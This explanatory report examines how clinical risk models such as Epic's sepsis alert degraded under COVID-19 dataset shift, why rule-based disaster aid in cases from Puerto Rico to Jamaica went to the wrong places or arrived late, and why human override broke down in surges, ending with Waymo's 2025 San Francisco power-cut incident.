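Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared alerts before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. They counted an alert when a patient's score reached 6, at most once per patient per day.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
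| 3 weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the third week before COVID-19 arrived and the third week after, the number of patients fell by 35% while the number of alerts rose by 43%. Wong and colleagues attribute the increase in alerts per patient to cancelled elective surgery, which kept healthier patients away, and to sicker patients in the remaining beds.

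A rough calculation shows that the cancellations alone can't explain the increase. If none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the same 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would have raised the share to only 14%. The actual share was 21%, so more than half of the increase must have come from higher scores among the remaining patients.

None of this requires any change in the software. If s(x) is the score for a patient with recorded information x, then

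share of patients with an alert = sum of p(x) over every x with s(x) ≥ 6

The function s was the same in April as in January, but p(x), the mix of patients, had changed, which is called covariate shift. The formula doesn't include the outcome, so counting alerts can't show whether the alerts were right.

Hospital routines also affect a model's inputs. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, in *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, note that many models treat a doctor's order for a certain test as a sign of risk. If a hospital starts ordering that test for everyone with a suspected infection, risk scores can rise even though patients are no sicker. They cite a study in which, for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the timing of the order mattered more in a model's predictions than the result.

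### Why Michigan switched it off

The University of Michigan's clinical AI committee paused the sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after the university's first COVID-19 admission, because nurses reported that there were too many. In a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) call the alerts spurious and say that the pandemic "fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis".

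COVID-19 could cause concept shift by changing how strongly a fever predicts bacterial sepsis. Suppose 20 of 100 feverish patients normally have bacterial sepsis. If 200 more patients arrive with a fever caused by COVID-19 alone, 20 of 300 have bacterial sepsis, and the chance for a feverish patient falls from 20% to about 7%. A model with weights from 2013 to 2015 would still give fever as much weight as before. Much of this error would disappear if the model also had each patient's COVID-19 test result and data from which to fit a weight for it.

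The evidence for concept shift at Michigan is weaker than the letter suggests. Wong and colleagues counted the alerts but did not measure their accuracy, so the description of them as spurious seems to rest on clinical judgement. Some alerts may have correctly identified patients who were about to deteriorate, since more than a quarter of hospital patients in the first wave needed intensive care or died. But hospitals had designed their response to alerts around bacterial sepsis, so even a correct alert could lead to the wrong treatment.

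Pausing the alerts was probably reasonable in either case. Karandeep Singh, a co-author of both papers, said in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that even well-resourced hospitals have limited capacity to respond to alerts. Raising the threshold would have reduced the workload while keeping some warnings, but it wouldn't have corrected the weight the model gave to fever. Nobody seems to have measured whether patients did better or worse without the alerts. The pause was temporary, and Michigan resumed alerts from the original model before adopting a new version in 2024.

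### Models measured across the start of the pandemic

In *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict at triage whether emergency patients at a hospital in Southampton, England, would need admission. The model combined many small decision trees and used information such as age, main complaint, vital signs and how the patient arrived. Its AUROC fell from 0.856 on 37,367 visits before the pandemic to 0.826 on 4,726 visits during the first weeks of the pandemic.

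The drop is small but statistically significant. When set to catch 75% of the patients who needed admission, the model raised more false alarms among those who went home. Yet its positive predictive value, the share of predicted admissions that were correct, went up because fewer people were coming in with minor injuries and a larger share of the remaining patients needed a bed. A hospital that monitored only positive predictive value would have concluded that the model had improved.

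Duckworth and colleagues could not tell whether the drop came from a different mix of patients or from a change in how patients' characteristics related to admission. Pure label shift cannot explain the drop, because it would have left the AUROC unchanged.

Other models kept their ranking ability. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* reports that the AUROC of a medical imaging model stayed relatively stable through the first wave, although the images had clearly changed (covariate shift), as had the model's outputs.

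In Western Australia, a hospital admission model continued to rank patients well by their likelihood of admission, but its bed forecasts became less accurate. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, trained the model on visits to one hospital in 2016 and 2017, then tested it without retraining on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. Its average AUROC was 0.875, slightly better than the 0.860 on the original data. But when they added up the predicted admissions for each day, the total was off by an average of 7.4 beds at a hospital that admitted roughly 60 patients a day, compared with almost nothing on the original data.

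Even a small change in the admission rate can produce an error of this size. The hospital admitted about 30.7% of emergency patients in the training years and 28.1% in 2022, when it saw 206 a day. A model calibrated to the old rate would predict about five too many admissions a day, however well it ranked the patients. Performance deteriorated most in early 2022, during the state's first major COVID-19 wave. Williams and colleagues measured large changes in patients' complaints (covariate shift) and a loss of calibration, which they class as concept drift.

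In intensive care, the direction of the error was hard to predict. *Conventional risk prediction models fail to accurately predict mortality risk* covers 444 COVID-19 patients in 40 Japanese units, of whom 69 died. Three older scores with fixed formulas overestimated deaths, and a newer Japanese model underestimated them. An earlier study had found more than twice the death rate among patients with similar values of one of these scores, APACHE II. The same score therefore corresponded to very different risks in two groups with the same disease, so no single correction would have worked in both places. This is concept shift, and differences in treatment or crowding that the score doesn't record may have caused it.

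### Models built during the crisis

Researchers also built hundreds of new models for COVID-19, from simple point scores to deep learning. Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) reviewed them for the *BMJ* in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, and updated the review until 2022. In their first update, with searches up to 7 April 2020, they assessed 66 models and recommended none.

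The final version of the review covers 731 new models or tests of existing ones. It concentrates on the 606 that predict who will catch COVID-19 or how ill a patient will become, and rates 545 of these at high risk of bias, 32 at unclear risk and 29 at low risk. Only eight models combined a low risk of bias with adequate performance, and Wynants and colleagues wanted further tests even of those. A high risk of bias means that a model's reported accuracy is probably too optimistic, so a hospital has no good reason to rely on the model, although it may still be useful.

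These models failed for different reasons from Epic's. They were designed for the new disease, but most had too little data. The median sample for developing a model was 414 patients, of whom 74 had the outcome the model was meant to predict, such as death. With so few cases, a model can easily *overfit*, meaning it picks up coincidences in the sample that do not recur in other patients. One early model predicted severe illness from two blood tests in 105 children, of whom eight were severely ill. It made no errors, but its developers had tested it on the same children they had used to build it.

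Other problems arose because researchers were working while the first patients were still ill. Some left out everyone who had neither died nor recovered by the end of the study. If 10 of 100 patients have died, 30 have gone home and 60 are still in hospital, leaving out the 60 gives a death rate of 25%. If nine of the 60 die later, the true rate is 19%. Before there were enough COVID-19 cases, some researchers used proxies, such as hospital admissions for influenza or other kinds of pneumonia.

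Haste and scarce data explain only part of this. A quarter of the 606 models had sound data and study design and fell short only in the statistical analysis, which the researchers could have done better even in a pandemic. Calibration plots were available for only 26%. Two of the eight better models, the PRIEST score and Carr's model, were built on an existing early-warning score, which usually takes less data than developing a new model.

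Later evidence has been broadly similar. *A Systematic Review of Predictor Composition, Outcomes, Risk of Bias, and Validation* recommends only one COVID-19 score for clinical use, the 4C Mortality Score. The first update of the *BMJ* review included several imaging models with reported AUROCs of 0.98 or more for diagnosing the disease. *A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance*, which tested a different chest X-ray model prospectively on patients in American hospitals, reports an AUROC of about 0.70.

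### What retraining can fix

In the Western Australian study, retraining on newer cases reduced the average daily error from 7.4 beds to between 4.0 and 4.5 and raised the AUROC to about 0.89. Retraining every six months worked as well as retraining every three months.

This is good evidence for retraining as routine maintenance, but weaker evidence that it helps in a sudden crisis. Even with retraining, the bed errors grew over the six years. Williams and colleagues retrained on all earlier data each time, so the first three months of 2022 would have made up only about 4% of the data at the next update. A wave can also begin and end between six-monthly updates.

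Giving more weight to recent cases can also fail if patients change again. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* describes surgical patients whose characteristics changed abruptly in the first wave and then partly returned to normal within months. A model refitted to the first wave could have been wrong again by the time it was ready. *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift* points out that hospitals could have used more complex ways of adapting a model only after the data had shifted, because nobody could foresee how large the shift would be.

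Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can train on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. The new version had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. It still produced 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that occurred within the next 12 hours. To catch 60% of cases, one hospital needed an alert threshold of 14 and another health system needed 37, so a threshold copied from elsewhere could be badly wrong.

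As of August 2025, 95 health care organisations used the new version for live predictions and more than 100 still used the original. Dutta and colleagues found no drift in the new version's performance between March and August 2024 at Mass General Brigham, a group of Boston-area hospitals. None of these tests covered a new pandemic, so the better results don't show how the model would perform in one.

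### When an alert changes the outcome

Retraining assumes that hospital records show what would have happened to each patient. Once staff act on alerts, this is no longer true. Let r be a patient's risk of sepsis without an alert, a the share of flagged patients whom staff treat early because of the alert, and e the proportion by which early treatment reduces the risk. The rate in the records is then

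r × (1 − a × e)

If r is 30%, staff treat 80% of flagged patients early, and treatment halves the risk, the recorded rate is 30% × (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) = 18%. The alerts are working, but a model retrained on these records would rate such patients at 18%. If the hospital's threshold is a risk of 20%, the alerts stop, the rate goes back up to 30%, and the next retraining brings them back. (All these numbers are invented.)

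A surge makes the records even harder to interpret. If overworked staff act on only 20% of the alerts, the recorded rate rises from 18% to 27%. Only the staff's response has changed, but the disease appears to have become more dangerous.

Feedback can also make a model look better than it is. Wong and colleagues (2026) used a common research definition of sepsis that requires organ failure, a laboratory culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order the culture and the antibiotics for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason. The patient then meets the definition, and the false alarm counts as a correct prediction. If 100 of 1,000 flagged patients really have sepsis and another 50 meet the definition only because of the alert, the share of correct alerts appears to be 15% instead of 10%.

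The two effects work in opposite directions, so a hospital may not know whether its records overstate or understate the model's accuracy. Wong and colleagues say there is no standard solution. As some reassurance, they note that the rate of sepsis did not change significantly when the new version replaced the old one. But all four health systems were already getting alerts from the old version, so this shows only that switching versions made little difference to the sepsis rate. The records used to train the new version may already reflect how staff responded to the old one.

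A model can also depend on what doctors already suspect before it issues an alert. The original Epic model used antibiotic orders as an input, and doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than a coin toss when tested using only data from before patients with sepsis had received tests or treatment. The new version seems less dependent on such clues, but its AUROC still fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues used only predictions from before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis. A model that relies on doctors' suspicions will be least useful when doctors are too busy to examine patients and order tests.

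Ventilator triage could produce an even stronger feedback loop. If a score gives a patient low priority and the patient dies without a ventilator, the death makes the prediction look correct. A model retrained on such records would rate similar patients as even less likely to survive, and nobody would learn how many of them a ventilator could have saved.

Hospitals can avoid the problem at first by running a model silently, as Mass General Brigham did, storing its predictions without showing them to staff. This is much harder once people rely on the alerts. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both Epic versions silently, but the hospitals needed them for patient care. Another option is to hide a random share of alerts, as in the Copenhagen trial, and retrain the model only on the patients whose alerts were hidden. But if the alerts help, some of those patients will be worse off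 because staff never saw their alerts.

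## Why does disaster aid go to the wrong places or arrive late?

Disaster aid mostly goes to the wrong places or arrives late because the rule or records used to allocate it contain an error or leave out a fact. Few of the documented cases involve advanced software. More often, officials applied a formula, or a contract required payment when a measurement crossed a threshold.

| Case | Who or what decided | What happened |
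|---|---|---|
| Supplies for Puerto Rico, 2017–18 | Officials using tracking software | They lost track of shipments |
| Drought insurance in Malawi, 2015–16 | Automatic trigger based on a crop model | The model assumed the wrong maize |
| Jamaica's hurricane bond, 2024 and 2025 | Automatic trigger based on air pressure | It paid for one destructive storm but not another |
| US hospital relief, 2020 | Formula applied by officials | Past revenue stood in for need |
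| Texas power cuts, 2021 | Grid operators and utilities following prepared plans | Cuts hit gas facilities that supplied power stations |
| Damage maps, tested in 2026 | Machine learning | Models did badly on unfamiliar disasters |
| Cash transfers in Togo, 2020 | Machine learning | Targeting improved, with some errors |

### Supplies that nobody could find

Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017. All 3.7 million residents lost electricity, and 95% of cell towers stopped working. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) sent most of its food and water by sea from Jacksonville, Florida. Officials decided what to send where and relied on software to track the supplies.

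*FEMA Mismanaged the Commodity Distribution Process* (2020), an audit by the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security, reports that FEMA lost track of about 38% of its shipments of essential supplies to Puerto Rico. Those 4,462 shipments were worth an estimated $257 million, and nearly all of them contained meals or water. Supplies that FEMA did track to their destination took an average of 69 days to get there. They took about 13 days to reach the island by sea, then spent 48 days in FEMA's custody and about another week on the way to the Puerto Rican government's distribution sites.

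The software was supposed to track containers by GPS transponder and record their arrival automatically. But FEMA had GPS data for only 3.4% of the shipments it moved within Puerto Rico. Stacked containers blocked the signals, and staff often didn't check that the transponders worked or enter their numbers. Technicians then updated the records by hand, long after the containers had moved.

Some information was already missing when the containers left the mainland. FEMA's headquarters recorded some orders late or not at all, so staff in Jacksonville often didn't know what was coming until it arrived. FEMA also let its shipping contractor open sealed containers and repack them to save space, and the contractor labelled the new loads only "relief supplies".

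In January 2018, FEMA changed the recorded final location of 2,402 shipments to an unknown staging area. Officials believed the supplies had arrived somewhere in Puerto Rico, but staff in Jacksonville thought that more than 1,500 containers might never have got there. An allocation program would have had no safe way to treat such records. It would send nothing more to towns that had received nothing if it counted the shipments as delivered, but counting them as lost would lead it to order replacements and add to the backlog at the port, much as repeat calls added to London's ambulance queue.

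FEMA disputed the auditors' conclusions and said it had eventually accounted for all but 19 of 9,775 containers. DHS OIG replied that this took months, and that some containers turned out to be empty or to hold different goods. FEMA's figure helps show how much was stolen or wasted, but not whether people had food and water in the first weeks.

The auditors' figures are also uncertain, because they come from the same unreliable tracking records. A survey of Puerto Rico's municipalities provides a partly independent check, although only about 30 of 78 replied. Those that replied reported that the first food and water, some of which came by air, took ten days on average to arrive. Only eight of 30 said the first delivery contained enough water.

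### Drought insurance that assumed the wrong maize

A *parametric trigger* is a rule that releases aid money automatically when a measured or modelled index crosses a threshold. Nobody has to inspect the damage first, so the money can arrive quickly. The disadvantage is *basis risk*, the chance that the index does not match the actual loss.

Malawi bought drought insurance of this kind for the 2015/16 growing season from African Risk Capacity (ARC), which insures African governments. Climate Home News' *G7-backed insurance 'too little, too late' for Malawi drought, report finds* puts the premium at $4.7 million. ARC's model uses rainfall to estimate crop losses and the number of people affected. According to Artemis, an insurance news site, each country has its own version of the model, with settings for details such as its main crops.

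Malawi declared a national emergency during a drought in April 2016. *The wrong model for resilience*, a report by the charity ActionAid, counts 6.7 million people without secure access to food. But the model used for Malawi's drought insurance estimated that the drought had affected few people, so the policy did not pay out.

African Risk Capacity later traced the error to the type of maize assumed in the model, which takes 120 to 140 days to grow. Many farmers had switched to a variety that takes 90 days. The season's rainfall was particularly bad for the faster variety, while the slower one survived the drought, as VOA reports.

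Maize is most vulnerable to drought around the time it flowers, so the same dry spell can ruin one variety and spare another. Suppose a 90-day variety flowers 50 days after planting and a 130-day variety flowers after 70 days. If no rain falls between day 40 and day 60, the first variety flowers in the middle of the dry spell, while the second flowers ten days after the rain returns. If farmers planted the first variety, a model set up for the second will wrongly predict a reasonable harvest, even with perfect rainfall data.

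This was concept shift, because the same rainfall now implied a different harvest. As in the first section's home ventilator example, the cause was a missing fact, in this case what people had planted.

After ARC corrected the crop in the model, the estimate passed the threshold and Malawi received $8 million, about $1.20 for each person without secure access to food. The money came nine months after the government had declared an emergency, even though speed was supposed to be the main advantage of this kind of insurance.

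ARC considers the episode evidence that its model is sound, since it produced a reasonable result with the right crop setting. ActionAid blames major defects in the model, the data and the process, but ARC rejects this explanation. ARC's evidence seems weak because people who already know that a disaster happened can look for a correction that makes the model's output match, and this reveals little about how well the model will work next time. The crop setting was also part of what Malawi had paid for. ARC could reduce this risk fairly cheaply by asking farmers each season what they have planted.

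### A hurricane bond that paid once

Jamaica has insured itself against hurricanes with *catastrophe bonds*. Investors put up money, which the country receives if a severe enough storm strikes. Otherwise, the investors get their money back, and they earn extra interest for taking the risk. The World Bank issued a $150 million catastrophe bond for Jamaica in 2024. Whether it paid out depended on a storm's path and central air pressure, which is lower in stronger storms.

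Hurricane Beryl passed just off the south coast in July 2024. The government declared the whole island a disaster area, but Insurance Journal (2024) reports that the air pressure did not fall low enough for a payout. Hurricane Melissa struck in October 2025, and World Bank (2025) announced that it met the conditions for the full $150 million. An independent firm confirmed the payout nine days after landfall, much faster than in Malawi.

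World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026) explains how the replacement bond works. It covers up to $200 million and divides the island and the surrounding sea into 19 boxes, each with its own pressure threshold. If a storm crosses a box with a pressure below the threshold, Jamaica gets at least 30% of the money, and more if the pressure is lower still. If payment starts at pressure P₁ and reaches the maximum at P₂, the share Jamaica receives for a storm with a pressure P between them is

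0.3 + 0.7 × (P₁ − P) / (P₁ − P₂)

Suppose that in one box P₁ is 950 millibars and P₂ is 920. A storm at 935 millibars pays 65%, or $130 million. A storm just under 950 pays $60 million, while one at 951 pays nothing, although the damage on the ground might be almost the same. (These thresholds are invented.)

The bond covers only the rarest storms. The modelled chance of any payout is 3.86% a year, or about 15% over the bond's four years (1 − (1 − 0.0386)⁴), so Jamaica will most likely receive nothing from it even if several damaging storms hit. For smaller disasters, the country has budget reserves, credit arranged in advance and a regional insurance scheme. After Beryl, Conor Meenan of the Centre for Disaster Protection argued that these other sources had given Jamaica enough money (Artemis' *Jamaica's disaster insurance funds sufficient for Beryl despite no cat bond payout*).

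*Jamaica's World Bank-brokered catastrophe bond fails to pay despite devastation* (Bretton Woods Project, 2024) questions the bond's design and notes that investors in such bonds were earning about 15% a year when the bonds did not pay out.

If Beryl was a failure at all, it was a different kind from the one in Malawi. The model in Malawi misjudged the harvest, and a better one would have led to an earlier payment. In Jamaica, nobody disputes the pressure reading, and better measurement would not have changed the result, because the contract is based on a storm's pressure and path, not on how many houses it destroys. Jamaica could buy coverage with a trigger that is easier to meet, but this would cost more. The new bond already pays investors 6.75% a year for the risk, compared with an expected loss of 2.48%.

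### Hospital relief that followed revenue

In 2020, the US government gave hospitals emergency money under the CARES Act, a pandemic relief law. Officials allocated it using formulas, without machine learning. NBER's *Racial Disparities in COVID-19 Hospital Funding* lists the factors as a hospital's past revenue, location, patients' insurance and number of COVID-19 patients. Past revenue mattered most.

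The money was meant to replace income that hospitals lost when they postponed ordinary care, and to pay for the response to COVID-19. Revenue is a much better guide to the lost income, since a hospital that normally earns more has more to lose, than to the cost of the response, because it depends on prices as well as on patients. Suppose two hospitals each treat 1,000 similar patients, but one receives $10,000 per patient from private insurers and the other receives $6,000 from public programmes. A grant of 2% of revenue gives the first hospital $200,000 and the second $120,000. The second hospital gets less for the same work, and it probably has smaller reserves too.

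In a 2020 *JAMA* article, Kakani and colleagues found that the counties with the largest share of Black residents received more aid per resident than other counties, $506 compared with $380 (as summarised by the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness, 2020). However, among counties that received similar amounts, those with a large share of Black residents had more COVID-19 and hospitals in worse financial shape.

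The second comparison is more informative than the averages because it shows whether the same amount of money corresponded to the same need. Someone who compared only the averages would conclude that the formula favoured these counties. Miller and colleagues used similar reasoning when they compared death rates among Black and White patients in the same SOFA priority group.

The government also gave extra money to hospitals with many COVID-19 patients and to *safety-net hospitals*, which treat many poor or uninsured people. Among 555 hospitals in *Enhanced COVID-19 Provider Relief, Hospital Finances, and Care for Medicare Inpatients*, those that qualified received about $100,000 per bed, and the others about $45,000. The hospitals that got more tended to have lower profit margins and more unpaid bills. Officials could therefore direct money towards financial need using data they already had,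 without a more complicated model.

### Power cuts that reduced the power supply

In February 2021, Texas had to ration electricity during a severe cold spell. Power stations froze or ran out of fuel while demand for heating rose. In the early hours of 15 February, the state's grid was minutes away from a failure that could have blacked it out entirely. The grid operator, ERCOT, ordered utilities to disconnect customers, and the cuts peaked at 20,000 megawatts. More than 4.5 million people lost power at some point, and at least 210 people died, most of them from causes connected to the outages.

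These figures come from *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), an inquiry by FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for the grid. It concludes that the operators were right to order the cuts. The problem was in the utilities' plans for choosing whom to disconnect. These plans protected critical users such as hospitals and police stations, but not most of the gas production and processing facilities that the inquiry surveyed. Some of these facilities lost power, which reduced the supply of gas to power stations and worsened the electricity shortage.

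A simple formula describes the feedback. Let G be the initial shortage, and let a be the amount of generation lost for each megawatt that operators cut. To close the gap, the total cut L has to cover both the initial shortage and the generation lost along the way, so L = G + aL, or

L = G / (1 − a)

If each megawatt cut also causes the loss of 0.1 megawatts of generation, operators facing a shortage of 10,000 megawatts have to cut about 11,100. If the loss is 0.5 megawatts, they have to cut 20,000, and if it reaches 1, no amount of cutting is enough. A gas facility may use little electricity compared with what a power station can generate from its gas, so even a few badly chosen cuts can raise the loss per megawatt.

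It is unknown how much the feedback between power cuts and gas shortages contributed to the crisis in Texas. FERC and NERC attribute a little over a fifth of the fall in gas production to power loss, but this includes power lost when the weather brought down lines. Freezing and other direct effects of the weather caused 58% of the fall. Among gas-fired generating units that had fuel problems, 60% already had them before the first power cuts. At gas processing plants, power loss accounted for 15% of the decline before the cuts and 21% on 17 February, when losses were greatest. The feedback was probably real, but most of the crisis would have happened without it.

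The facilities were unprotected partly because of an administrative form. Gas companies could apply for critical status, but the Texas form said it did not apply to "field services", which may have discouraged producers from applying. The state regulator changed the wording the following month.

Protecting more users also lengthens outages for other customers when power cuts are very large. Texas already had to reserve at least a quarter of its load for automatic emergency disconnection, in addition to the critical users. This left utilities with few circuits to rotate among during the largest cuts, so the same customers stayed without power for longer. A state law passed in June 2021 requires officials to map the facilities that the electricity supply depends on, and only those prepared to operate in a weather emergency can count as critical. That condition is sensible because sending scarce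 power to a frozen gas well would do little good.

### Damage maps for unfamiliar disasters

Aid agencies can use satellite images to decide where to send help, and machine learning can label thousands of damaged buildings much faster than people. But a new disaster may look different from those in the training data. A burned house may be a patch of ash, while a flooded house can look almost normal from above.

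Researchers usually report an F1 score, because ordinary accuracy is misleading when most buildings are undamaged. If TP is the number of damaged buildings the model finds, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of damaged buildings it misses, then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Suppose 200 of 1,000 buildings are damaged, and a model correctly flags 50 of them but also flags 70 undamaged ones. It labels 780 buildings correctly, an accuracy of 78%, but it misses three quarters of the damaged buildings, and its F1 score is only 31%.

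*Bridging Transferability and Discriminability via Positive-Unlabeled Domain Adaptation for Building Damage Mapping* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 14 disasters and tested it on three others. The training data excluded all tornadoes, so the 2011 Joplin tornado was a new type of disaster for the model. *Improved MambdaBDA Framework for Robust Building Damage Assessment Across Disaster Domains* (Gençoğlu and Ekenel, 2026) tested a leading model, which had scored 78% on its usual benchmark, on three disasters from outside that benchmark.

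| New disaster | F1, original model | F1, best improved version | What the improvement used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joplin tornado | 39% | 92% | 400 damaged buildings marked by people |
| Lower Puna volcano, Hawaii | 30% | 83% | The same |
| Santa Rosa wildfire, California | 41% | 91% | The same |
| Pakistan floods | 30% | 57% | Changes to the model, no local data |
| Hurricane Ida, Louisiana | 41% | 47% | The same |
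| Turkey earthquake | 25% | 27% | The same |

The first three scores aren't comparable with the last three, because Wang and colleagues only asked whether each building was damaged, while Gençoğlu and Ekenel's model also had to find the buildings and assign one of four damage levels. Even so, a few local examples seem to help much more than a better design.

The Turkish result is worse than the overall score suggests, because almost all of that score came from finding buildings rather than grading their damage. Finding buildings counts for 30% of the overall score, and the model scored 84% on it, which contributes 25 points. The grading measure is strict, since failure on one damage level pulls the whole grading score towards zero, but the model also scored only 18% on destroyed buildings alone. Even a version trained on other images of the same earthquake reached only 48% overall. Part of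 the problem was the data, since damaged buildings were rare in these images and the pictures from before and after the earthquake did not line up well.

A response team also could not have known which improvement to choose. The version that did best on the Pakistan floods did slightly worse than the original on Hurricane Ida. Some methods that adapt a model using unlabelled images also did well on one disaster but worse than the original model on another. One scored 76% on the volcano but 24% on the wildfire, where the unadapted model scored 41%.

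Methods that try to make images of a new disaster resemble images of past ones overall can fail when the proportion of damaged buildings differs. If 10% of buildings were damaged in past disasters and 40% are damaged in the new one, a close overall match forces some damaged buildings to look like undamaged ones. This change in proportion is called label shift. Correcting for it alone is not enough, because the damage also looks different.

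Wang and colleagues avoid this by having people mark some damaged buildings in the new disaster. A second classifier learns from the marked buildings and assigns provisional labels to the others only where its confidence is high. The main model then learns from both sets of buildings. The method needs no examples of undamaged buildings and no estimate of how many buildings are damaged.

Marking 400 buildings is a modest amount of work in a large disaster, but the choice of buildings could matter a great deal. The first confirmed damage may all come from one district that is easy to reach. If buildings elsewhere collapsed differently, the model may miss them, and aid would again go to the places that were easiest to see.

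### Togo's cash transfers

Togo's government used machine learning to decide who would get some of its emergency cash payments during the COVID-19 pandemic. It had no complete register of household incomes. Researchers surveyed a sample of people about their living standards and trained a model to recognise signs of poverty in mobile-phone records. The programme then gave priority to the phone users the model rated poorest.

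*Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) compared a phone-based model with the geographic methods the government had considered, such as paying everyone in the poorest areas. The model made 4% to 21% fewer *exclusion errors*, which are poor people whom a programme wrongly leaves out. For example, if a geographic method missed 50 of every 100 poor people, the model would miss about 40 to 48.

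The model was therefore better than the available alternatives, but not by a huge margin. It made 9% to 35% more exclusion errors than methods that use a complete social register, but Togo had no such register, and building one during a pandemic would have been slow. The phone records also didn't cover people without phones, so a government that uses this method needs another way to reach them.

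## Can people override the system when everything fails at once?

People can usually override one bad decision, but rarely hundreds at the same time. When a single problem causes a system to refer many uncertain cases to staff at once, they can't keep up. Often they can only stop the whole system, which works only if someone notices the problem early and something else can take over. People also misjudge which recommendations to override. In experiments, they correct some bad ones, accept others, and overrule some good ones.

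### Approving, intervening and stopping

Human control over an automated system usually takes one of three forms. With *approval*, nothing happens until a person agrees to the decision. With *monitoring*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and intervenes if something looks wrong. With a *stop*, a person takes the whole system out of use, and staff switch to the fallback.

| What people need | Approving each decision | Monitoring and intervening | Stopping the system |
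|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Some for every case, so the work grows with demand | Constant attention, and enough warning to act before harm occurs | Little for the decision, more for clearing up unfinished cases |
| Information | The facts of the case, not just the recommendation | Live signs that a decision is going wrong | Totals across all cases, such as the length of a queue |
| Skill | Judging the case independently | Spotting rare errors among many good decisions | Recognising a general failure and running the fallback |
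| Authority | Refusing a recommendation without penalty | Changing a decision already under way | Halting a service that others depend on |

Two recent accounts of oversight list similar requirements. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds that overseers must notice the relevant signs and interpret them correctly, and that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring.

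Human approval fails first in a surge. Melbourne received 201 ambulance calls in 15 minutes during the 2016 thunderstorm asthma event. If a person needed 30 seconds to approve each call's priority code, the approvals would have taken about 100 minutes of work, enough to occupy seven people for the full 15 minutes.

Authority to override is also not enough. Seattle's dispatchers can ignore the AI's prompts without penalty, but that doesn't give them more time or information. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on drone swarms in disaster response, Longo (2026) warns that operators can remain formally responsible after they have lost any practical chance to interrupt the system. They then tend to get the blame when it fails.

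### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A power cut in San Francisco showed how a system that handles most cases well can run short of human help in a crisis. The cut affected nearly a third of the city and put many traffic lights out of action. Waymo had hundreds of driverless taxis in the area. A robotaxi fleet is not a triage system, but the people who help Waymo's cars remotely were in short supply that day, and the cars that stopped to wait for them delayed emergency crews.

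Waymo's driving software uses machine learning, but the problem arose from a simple protocol for getting human help. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. A car also requests a remote assistant's confirmation that it is safe to proceed, but only when the software has low confidence, and it waits for the answer.

Waymo (2026) and the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), both filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, describe what happened. The agency filed its comments on behalf of the city's emergency management, fire and police departments as well.

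| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | The first traffic lights go dark, and the cars cope |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation behind the power cut and have to move a Waymo car out of the way |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a disabled Waymo car blocks its way |
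| 5:28 p.m. | City staff first call Waymo about the ambulance |
| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for another fire, and the city tells driverless car companies to avoid the area |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports about driverless cars |

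The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. SFMTA does not mention what happened to the patient.

Waymo reported that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and in over 96% of these the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff had to retrieve the car in the rest, fewer than 64 cases. The company cautioned that many of the stops were unrelated to dark traffic lights, since the count includes cars held up by congestion or other drivers.

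City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. The calls totalled 2 hours and 36 minutes, and the city believes staff spent most of this time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Meanwhile, the city's 911 centre was handling about 40% more calls than on an average day.

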